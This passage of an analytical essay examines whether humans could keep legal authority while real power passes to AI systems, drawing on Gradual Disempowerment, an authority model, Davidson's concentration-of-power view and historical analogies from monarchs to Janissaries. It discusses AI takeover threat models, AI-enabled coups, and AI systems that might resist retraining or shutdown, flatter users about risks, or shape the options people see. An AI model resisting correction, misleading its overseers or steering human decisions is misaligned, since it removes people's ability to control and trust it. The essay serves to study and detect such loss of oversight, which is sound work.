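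Evidence on former slaveholders in American legislatures doesn't fill the gap, because they mainly lost wealth rather than office. The Indian survey compares villages at a single time, so it can show that landlords help workers more in some villages than in others, but not whether landlords became more generous after a 1992 constitutional amendment strengthened village councils. Maharashtra's reservations would allow a better test. Researchers could record landlords' loans and gifts before and during a term in which the law bars Marathas from heading the council, and see whether landlords spend more on votes when they can't hold the office themselves.

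## Whether power could pass to AI systems while humans keep legal authority

The reforms described in earlier sections changed the law but often left wealth, organisation and force in the same hands. By contrast, AI systems might come to control most of what happens while people keep every vote, office and title deed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen in small steps, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

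### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need people, and that need may protect people more than their deliberate choices do. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and not to provoke them too far. Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to labour.

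The main evidence for this premise comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Norway is an exception, since it remained a democracy after it found oil. Institutions that developed while a state needed its people can apparently outlast that need, at least for some decades.

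The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts the overall argument, doubts that taxes are the crucial link. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or to stop working. He also thinks institutions often serve people badly already. If so, being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and people have less to lose when they are no longer needed.

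The next premise is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them far fewer jobs to move to. Governments could then fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders as human ones sometimes do. This forecast depends on how complete the replacement is. If even a few essential jobs still required people, those workers could strike. Wages could rise for a while even if the forecast is right. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, they grow at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

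Voting and ownership would continue but have less influence over what happens. For example, a housing minister might ask an AI system how to lower rents. The system considers several hundred policies and presents three. The minister picks one, the system drafts the bill, and parliament passes it after asking another copy of the system to explain it. A third copy then decides which building permits comply. Elected officials have made every decision the constitution gives them, but AI systems have made most of the choices that determine rents, either before or after the officials voted.

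Competition pushes institutions to hand decisions to AI. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals in the same way. People also can't easily use one institution to fix the problems in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, for example, those people come to depend on it for income when it no longer needs their work and taxes.

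Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure land, energy or food, which could end in extinction. The case for relative disempowerment needs fewer assumptions, because absolute disempowerment also requires that whatever controls the economy stop providing for people even though supporting them has become cheap.

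### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) formalises part of this argument in an economic model. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In the model, a boss has formal authority over a subordinate. Several projects are possible, some of them harmful, and neither person knows at first which is which.

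The boss learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who is informed picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability

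(1 − E) × e.

Now put a human in the boss's place and an AI system in the subordinate's. The numbers are invented.

| | Human informed (E) | AI informed (e) | Human decides | AI decides in effect | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Later | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The law is the same in both rows, and the human has the right to reject any recommendation. Real authority has still moved almost entirely to the AI, because the human rarely knows enough to use that right. Most of the change comes from the fall in E. If E had stayed at 0.6, raising e to 0.99 would have increased the AI's share only from 0.36 to 0.40.

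How much the human loses depends on how closely the AI's aims match the human's. Let α (alpha) be the value to the human of the AI's favourite project, as a share of the value of the human's own favourite. If that favourite is worth 100, the human can expect to gain

100 × E + 100 × (1 − E) × e × α,

before subtracting the cost of becoming informed.

| Agreement (α) | Human's expected gain, earlier | Human's expected gain, later |
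|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 14 |

With perfect agreement, the human gains from losing real authority, since the AI more often finds a good project. The human does equally well with or without real authority when agreement (α) is about 0.95. If less checking also saves time worth 10, that threshold falls to about 0.78. So it isn't always a mistake to let a well-informed AI decide, but a human who understands one decision in twenty will have trouble estimating α.

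### Why people stop checking

In the model, being informed rather than uninformed is worth 100 × (1 − αe) to the human. If α is 1, that value falls from 10 to 1 as e rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so a busy person would sensibly stop checking. If α is 0.5, it falls only from 55 to about 50, and checking remains worthwhile. The danger is that someone who believes α is 1 when it is 0.5 will stop checking and gain 52 instead of the 99 they expect.

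People may also check less because checking gets harder. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss who has too many subordinates or too little time before a decision is due approves more proposals without examining them. An official with a 40-hour week can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 recommendations, but about 14 seconds on each of 10,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that one expert can reliably oversee as a central question for human oversight.

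A signature is therefore weak evidence about E. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that reviewers need enough time and competence, and that a system may have technical access beyond what anyone authorised.

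In the model, a human subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so bosses sometimes do better by overruling less often. AI systems presumably don't get discouraged, so people have one less reason to give up control over them.

The model also leaves out competition, which is central to gradual disempowerment. In the model, an informed boss always gets her way. But a minister who fully understands that an automated army is dangerous may still approve it because a hostile neighbour has one. An agreement with the neighbour might restore the minister's control, but better information would not.

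### Whether law and property would protect people

In a January 2025 comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the writer Matthew Barnett argued that people who no longer work can still live well if they own property. Retirees earn no wages but live on savings, investments and government support. Similarly, people could own land, businesses and shares in an economy that AI systems run, and the law would protect their property even though they could not defend it by force.

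But retirees vote, and the judges and police officers who protect them have parents and expect to grow old. Retirees' security therefore depends partly on people doing things that AI might take over. The comparison works better if people still staff the courts and the police, or if the AI systems that replace them reliably uphold the law.

Barnett argues at greater length in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that losing relative power need not make anyone worse off. Many aristocrats, for example, prospered while industrialists overtook their class. Suppose that people own 95 percent of all wealth and AI-run firms that are accountable to nobody own 5 percent. Human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the firms' wealth by 15 percent. After forty years, people are seven times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen to a third. Barnett would not necessarily object, because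 he thinks that AI systems with sophisticated minds may deserve freedom and a part in shaping the future. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore partly about values, which forecasts cannot settle.

Some writers would go further and let AI systems own property themselves. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this would give them a stake in the legal system. If AI systems seized human property, each would have to fear that its own might be taken next. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best to disable the other, whatever the other did. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would let the two sides trade repeatedly, so each would lose the benefits of that trade by attacking.

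Fear that their own property will be taken next restrains owners from seizing others' property only if they can't confine the seizures to a particular group. American settlers, for example, took land from Native peoples for generations without making their own titles insecure. AI property rights would also give AI systems a lawful way to accumulate wealth, so these rights might make humans less likely to lose wealth through violence but more likely to see their share of it shrink. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets instead.

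### Whether power would go to the people who control AI

If AI systems own nothing, the income from their work goes to their owners. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, therefore thinks that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a real danger but is wrong about who would benefit. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, he agrees that most citizens could lose their influence once nobody needs their labour. But he sees little reason for the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies to lose theirs.

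He argues that owners can have AI invest for them, so their wealth should grow as fast as anyone's. In the example above, the human share would then stay at 95 percent, though a few people might hold nearly all of it. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. He adds that leaders with truthful AI advisers would see their own loss of power coming. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to prevent it, and Olson expected groups that small to organise well.

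Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route to concentration. The head of a state or company could use AI systems loyal only to that person to seize power without the cooperation of soldiers or officials.

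Mowshowitz rejects the assumption that owners stay in control. He expects many owners to let AI systems act independently, because directing them closely is slow and owners who insist on it will lose to competitors who don't. In the model, an owner's E can fall just as a citizen's can. The owner is protected only if α stays high, meaning the AI keeps serving the owner's aims and not merely a target such as profit. Similarly, an AI system may follow a ministry's rules faithfully and still not do what the minister wants.

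Davidson describes how even owners could lose power. Companies might sell flattering AI systems that play down long-term risks, and customers might prefer them. People who insisted on truthful AI would then become a shrinking minority. He finds this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less likely than a concentration of power.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies already influence decisions in other organisations. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to organisations that take advice from commercial AI. The company that trains a model limits what the model will recommend, and customers can change their instructions but not the training. Park used 20 scenarios with two options each to test whether models would reverse their advice when circumstances gave them good reason to.

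Park measures how hard a reversal is by how far the model must move from its usual behaviour. If it normally chooses one option with probability p, the minimum shift is

½ × ln(0.5/p) + ½ × ln(0.5/(1 − p)).

This comes to 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so the model with the firmer habits is about three times as hard to move. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after the training that instils its developer's values, and found the later version substantially less able to change its recommendation. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid.

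Some of that rigidity is deliberate, since a model that any customer can talk out of its trained behaviour is unsafe. But it gives the company that trained the model part of the real authority over a customer's decisions. This fits Davidson's forecast better than Kulveit's, although a company may not foresee everything its model learns in training.

### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt

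The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that either transfer of power will happen soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

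Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Organisations can refuse even a very capable system permission to spend money or change records. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do, supervising it and auditing the results. In the model, this work keeps E from collapsing.

Slow adoption would help even if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people would lose influence to AI. Davidson points out that people could notice a gradual loss and respond to it, perhaps with AI's help, whereas a coup would leave them no time. But people may also gradually lose the means to respond. For example, a legislature that noticed it no longer understood its own laws would need AI systems to rewrite them.

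The forecast of slow adoption already fits some institutions poorly. AI laboratories face few of the barriers that hospitals and courts face, and they have quickly handed work to AI. They also build the systems that everyone else will use, so AI capabilities could change faster than other institutions can adapt.

### Evidence of delegation in 2025 and 2026

Figures on how much work AI does can't by themselves show who is in charge. For example, if an AI laboratory's agents went from completing a quarter of the research tasks staff gave them to completing half in six months, the increase alone wouldn't show whether the agents had gained power over the staff.

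Such numbers would be good evidence that the laboratory had delegated work. In the model, they would point to a rise in e but give no information about E. People would still be handing over the tasks, and a researcher who chooses the question, understands the answer and can drop the project has kept real authority. To tell whether power had moved, we would need to know who chooses the questions and whether staff can still judge the results.

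If people rarely overrule an AI system, that doesn't show whether it dominates them or obeys them. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject. An AI system that has learned what its users accept could likewise avoid proposing what they would reject, so they would rarely overrule it even if they held the power.

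The share of steps that people approve can be a misleading measure of their control over an AI system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They had replaced routine approval with monitoring, which may have given them more control.

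Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice are more revealing. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, although all had taken a course on using AI. The doctors had full authority to reject the advice but often failed to use that authority well. The trial was small and used written cases, so it is weak evidence of how often this harms patients.

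Governments use AI too, but titles and announcements are weak evidence of who has control. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, which did not have the legal powers of a minister. Its real influence depends on whether officials examine its recommendations on contracts. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI for a second opinion. A politician who also consults colleagues and civil servants can easily ignore such advice.

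The law gives AI systems almost no formal standing. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* explains that they are property, so they can't keep what they earn or make enforceable contracts of their own. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting them legal personhood. Such laws block one route to power, openly owning assets. They do not affect (1 − E) × e, because an AI system can write the recommendation that a human signs without being a legal person. Mowshowitz also expects many people would agree to act as an AI system's front.

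Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the AI share of GDP and the complexity of legislation. Most of these would measure how much people delegate to AI. They also suggest measuring how effectively democratic processes still change outcomes. That comes closer to measuring power, as does Dahl's old test of who gets their way when people want different things.

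Suppose an AI system decides 94 percent of a bank's loan applications. If the directors order it to lend more to small farms and it does so the following month, they have delegated work but kept their power. If lending hardly changes, and each attempt to find out why ends in a report that the system wrote and the directors can't evaluate, real authority has moved to the system, even though the directors still hold every vote on the board. To tell which has happened, the bank would need someone who can count the farm loans without the system's help.

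## Whether the history of elites is a good guide to AI

Writers who warn that people could keep legal authority but lose real power often appeal to history, but they choose different comparisons, which lead to different forecasts. People might end up like newly enfranchised citizens whose votes achieve little because someone richer offsets them. They might resemble Southern planters after the Civil War, who lost much of their wealth but kept public office. Or they might resemble monarchs who kept the throne while ministers governed.

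### Citizens and planters

In the offset model, landowners respond to a wider franchise by spending more on influence. If AI followed the same pattern, laws giving people more say over it would lead whoever profits from it to spend more on lobbying and persuasion, until the laws made little difference. But AI systems have no money of their own, so for now the counterparts to the landowners are AI companies and their shareholders. The conflict is therefore between groups of people, which fits Davidson's forecast of power concentrated in a few human hands better than a future in which all humans lose power.

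The planters suggest a more hopeful forecast for people than the kings and aristocrats whom writers on AI mostly use as examples, whatever one thinks of the planters' cause. Bellani and colleagues found that former slaveholders lost wealth but gained committee seats, and Southern legislatures passed laws that helped landowners recover. People who had lost their wages could likewise use parliaments to tax AI firms or to reserve shares in them for the public.

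However, the planters also had land, family connections and armed supporters, and they understood the laws they passed. A parliament that needed AI systems to draft and explain a tax on AI firms would find its legal powers harder to use, and its members would be more like monarchs than planters.

### Monarchs who kept the title

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and "efficient" parts, which do the work of governing. He put Queen Victoria at the head of the dignified part and the prime minister at the head of the efficient part. Ministers were still the Queen's servants in name, but he called this a fiction.

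According to Bagehot, monarchs a century earlier had already lost the power to choose policy but could still choose ministers. Robert Walpole, who led the government from 1721 to 1742, had to manage the court as well as Parliament, because an intrigue there could remove him from office. By the 1860s the House of Commons in effect chose the prime minister, and the Queen had a real choice only when there was no obvious leader.

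People might lose power to AI in the same order, giving up control of individual decisions first and the choice of AI system later. A ministry that can't judge its AI system's advice on housing may still be able to switch suppliers, and a supplier that fears this has a reason to keep the ministry satisfied.

In 1834 William IV still had the legal right to dismiss his ministers, but he had little real choice over who governed. When he dismissed Lord Melbourne's government that year, Melbourne's opponents failed to win a majority at the election that followed, and Melbourne was prime minister again about five months after his dismissal.

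Japan's emperors kept legal authority while military leaders governed for most of the time between 1192 and 1867. These leaders usually held the title of shogun, which the emperor formally granted. The retired emperor Go-Toba raised an army against the shogunate in 1221, lost within weeks and died in exile. Emperor Go-Daigo restored imperial rule in 1333, but only for three years. Some shoguns, several of them children, also became figureheads, and regents from the Hōjō family governed in their name for more than a century.

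The emperor's title still had some value. In 1858 Emperor Kōmei refused to approve a trade treaty with the United States. The shogunate signed it anyway, and its opponents rallied around him. Ten years later, armies from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū defeated the shogun's forces in the name of Kōmei's young son, and men from those domains then ran much of the new government.

A title without power can help a challenger who has power. If people kept their legal authority over AI, an army or company that took their side could act for an elected government, so it would not have to justify a coup. But holding legal authority doesn't ensure that such a challenger will exist, and the men who rescued the emperor largely governed for themselves.

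### Whether monarchs lost power gradually

Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

Another commenter objects that kings lost their power through force and the threat of force, not through small, unnoticed steps. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne when he too defied Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the parallel would be AI systems taking some countries by force and other countries then surrendering.

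Yet the end of the process is hard to date. Reynolds (2000), in *A prince, too, can do his bit*, notes that the British are vague about when their monarchs became figureheads, but always place it long ago. The two observations are compatible, because war and revolution settled who would win if Crown and Parliament clashed, and after that power could move without another open fight.

People mostly defer to AI because it is convenient, not because they have lost a fight with it, as Charles I did with Parliament. They can still change their minds, and would lose much less by doing so than he did.

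### AI as a newcomer

Planters and kings were defending power they already had. AI systems have no old position to defend, so in many ways people are the established elite and AI is the newcomer.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge develops this comparison in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics. Industry needed a great deal of capital, yet within one or two centuries the aristocracy had become a minor force. Millidge thinks this happened because most of the growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and went to new firms. Someone who invests across today's large companies could miss the equivalent growth in an AI economy. Shareholders also know far less than managers about what a company is doing, so people might own AI firms without controlling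 them.

Millidge adds that old owners can't keep their share unless they capture all the new wealth. Their share halves after 69 rounds of growth if 1 percent of what they hold passes to newcomers in each round, and after about seven rounds if 10 percent does.

This calculation leaves out wealth that flows back. Suppose that in each round a fraction *l* of human wealth passes to AI-run firms, while taxes return a fraction *r* of those firms' wealth to people. The human share then settles at

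r / (l + r).

If *l* is 10 percent and *r* is 5 percent, people end up with a third of all wealth. If *r* is 30 percent instead, they end up with three quarters. The outcome therefore depends on whether people can still write and enforce tax law.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also compares people to aristocrats in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He fears people would become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand. Duvenaud's understanding is that the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, but Millidge thinks many of their descendants live at least as well as they would have without industrialization.

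Commenters on Millidge's essay dispute the history. One points out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the families that survived and overlooks the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. A third argues that aristocrats never had a single class interest, because many invested in industry and profited from it.

Another commenter raises the stronger objection that AI might work for its owners, which Davidson also expects. By contrast, an eighteenth-century duke could not create an industrialist who wanted only to make him richer.

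The industrial comparison also assumes continued growth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's scenario and others like it for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment could cause a political crisis that slows or stops AI development. In France and Russia, revolution did more than market competition to remove the aristocracy, so gradual decline describes Britain better than much of Europe.

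### AI as an administrator

Merchants and industrialists built up wealth of their own, which AI systems can't legally do. Professional administrators may be a closer match for AI, because they gained influence through what they knew while someone else held formal authority. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber compared a political master among trained officials to an amateur among experts. He thought even an absolute monarch was powerless against their superior knowledge. In the authority model, such a ruler corresponds to a boss with a low chance of being informed.

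The newsletter essay *AI, the Shadow Prince* similarly uses Machiavelli's warnings about ministers to argue that AI can take power by becoming indispensable, without seizing formal authority. Machiavelli also thought that a prince with no judgement of his own would gain little from several advisers, because he could not reconcile their advice. A government minister who consults three AI systems instead of one could have the same trouble.

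Human officials have limits that AI systems may not have. Officials retire, they can examine only so many files, and they and their families live under the laws they administer.

### Shared aims and coordination

An elite in the offset model has a rent to defend. AI systems earn no income for themselves, but a system with almost any lasting goal will achieve more of that goal if nobody retrains it or switches it off. It could therefore have a similar reason to resist people's decisions.

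The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that enough AI systems would collude against people. He expects little cooperation between Chinese and American systems, just as rich people in different countries seldom act together. Mowshowitz replies that collusion is not necessary, because people could lose control through competition between organisations even if no system is working against them.

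Cowen's doubt matters most for the comparison with enfranchised citizens, since members of an elite have to act together to offset a reform. It matters much less for the other comparisons, because industrialists did not have to conspire against aristocrats, and British ministers took over the monarch's powers while competing with one another for office.

If AI systems did need to act together, copies of one model might manage it more easily than landowners, who are each tempted to leave the work to their neighbours. If every copy wants the same result in the world, none gains by leaving the work to another.

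But copies don't necessarily share an aim. Two copies that represent opposite sides in a lawsuit work against each other, and copies that care only about finishing their own tasks could be as divided as landowners. The danger is greater if training gives a model a preference about the world that stays the same whatever its task. Copies also share their flaws, so a developer who catches one misbehaving can retrain them all, which no reformer could do with the planters.

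### What people could withhold

Excluded groups in the past had some leverage. Poor Europeans could threaten revolt, which may be why some of them got the vote, and freed people in the American South could refuse to work in gangs.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects people without jobs to have more time for protest but less protection from the state. If 30 or 40 percent of people could spend all day blocking roads, governments might suppress protests that they tolerate now. Governments would also have less reason to let people move freely, since few would be travelling to work. But a government that still had to win elections might prefer to pay such a large group rather than fight it.

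Under the commitment theory, people who can never threaten a revolution have no way to win the vote. People today already have it, but a government can take it away, as states in the American South did with laws passed in the 1890s and 1900s. If AI made revolt impossible, people who lost the vote would have no obvious way to win it back.

People control the power stations and data centres that AI systems run on, and they could switch them off. This gives people one kind of leverage that aristocrats lacked against industrialists. But the threat of a shutdown becomes less credible as hospitals, banks and food suppliers come to depend on those systems, because it would harm the people who ordered it.

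### No government outside humanity

Black Southerners regained the vote partly because the federal government could overrule the states. It had an army, a tax base and voters that the planters did not control. Humanity has no outside government that could intervene in the same way if AI systems gained power.

This matters for whether a loss of power would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls a loss permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives several reasons people might lose those means. They might no longer have the skills to govern without AI, and removing it from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated. AI systems in control might also decline to hand power back.

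Independent AI systems could do part of the job of an outside government by checking the AI systems that run the economy. They would need their own developers, computers and funding, because a checker built on the same model as the system it checks may share its faults. People would also need a way to tell whether the checkers were still acting in human interests.

### Aims that developers choose

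The best reason to doubt all of these comparisons is that AI developers try to choose their systems' goals, whereas voters could never choose what their landlords wanted. If the developers succeed, AI could make most decisions the way people would like.

The nearest precedent may be rulers who raised their own servants. From the late fourteenth century, Ottoman sultans took Christian boys from their families, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and officials. For a long time the soldiers, called Janissaries, could not marry while they served, so that no family would compete for their loyalty. By the late sixteenth century many had married, taken up trades and enrolled their sons in the corps. In 1622 Janissaries overthrew and killed Sultan Osman II. The corps survived for another two centuries, until Sultan Mahmud II destroyed it with the help of loyal artillery troops.

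Developers have better tools than the sultans had. They can test thousands of copies of a model, study its internal workings and retrain it. But they may give it aims they did not intend, and its behaviour may change when it has more power or faces unfamiliar situations.

Successful training might not protect the public either. The sultans wanted soldiers loyal to them, not to their subjects. AI that faithfully served a few companies or heads of state would leave most people without power.

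### What would favour each comparison

| People would resemble | What they would keep | Evidence that would favour the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Newly enfranchised citizens | Votes | Spending on influence rises after a law restricts AI, and the law changes little |
| Planters | Offices and the ability to use them | Legislatures tax AI firms, and people's share of wealth recovers |
| Monarchs | Titles and signatures | People rarely refuse AI advice, and their refusals don't last |
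| Landed aristocrats | Existing wealth | People grow richer, but firms that no person directs gain a larger share |

RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A fall in overrides alone would not show who is in control.

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how group decisions change when AI systems join the group. Suppose seven officials decide by majority and AI systems take over three seats. If the systems vote together, they need only one human ally to win, while the humans need all four of their own votes. If AI systems take a fourth seat, they need no human votes. Observers could detect this change by counting seats. It resembles the rise of a new class inside an old institution.

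The count would miss what RAND calls agenda control, in which AI has no vote but shapes the options that people see, as it did for the housing minister in the earlier example. This is closer to a monarch's dependence on ministers. To detect it, someone would have to list the options without the system's help and compare that list with the system's.

GARP, an association of risk managers, proposes a more practical standard. A person has real command only if they know what they are delegating, can intervene before an action becomes irreversible and can withdraw the system's authority at once. An organisation can test the last condition by suspending its AI system for a week on a date kept from the system and its supplier. If staff can carry on without it and then choose a different system, they are in a stronger position than William IV was in 1834. If they have to restore the old system within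 hours, they could not really dismiss it, even though they had the right to.
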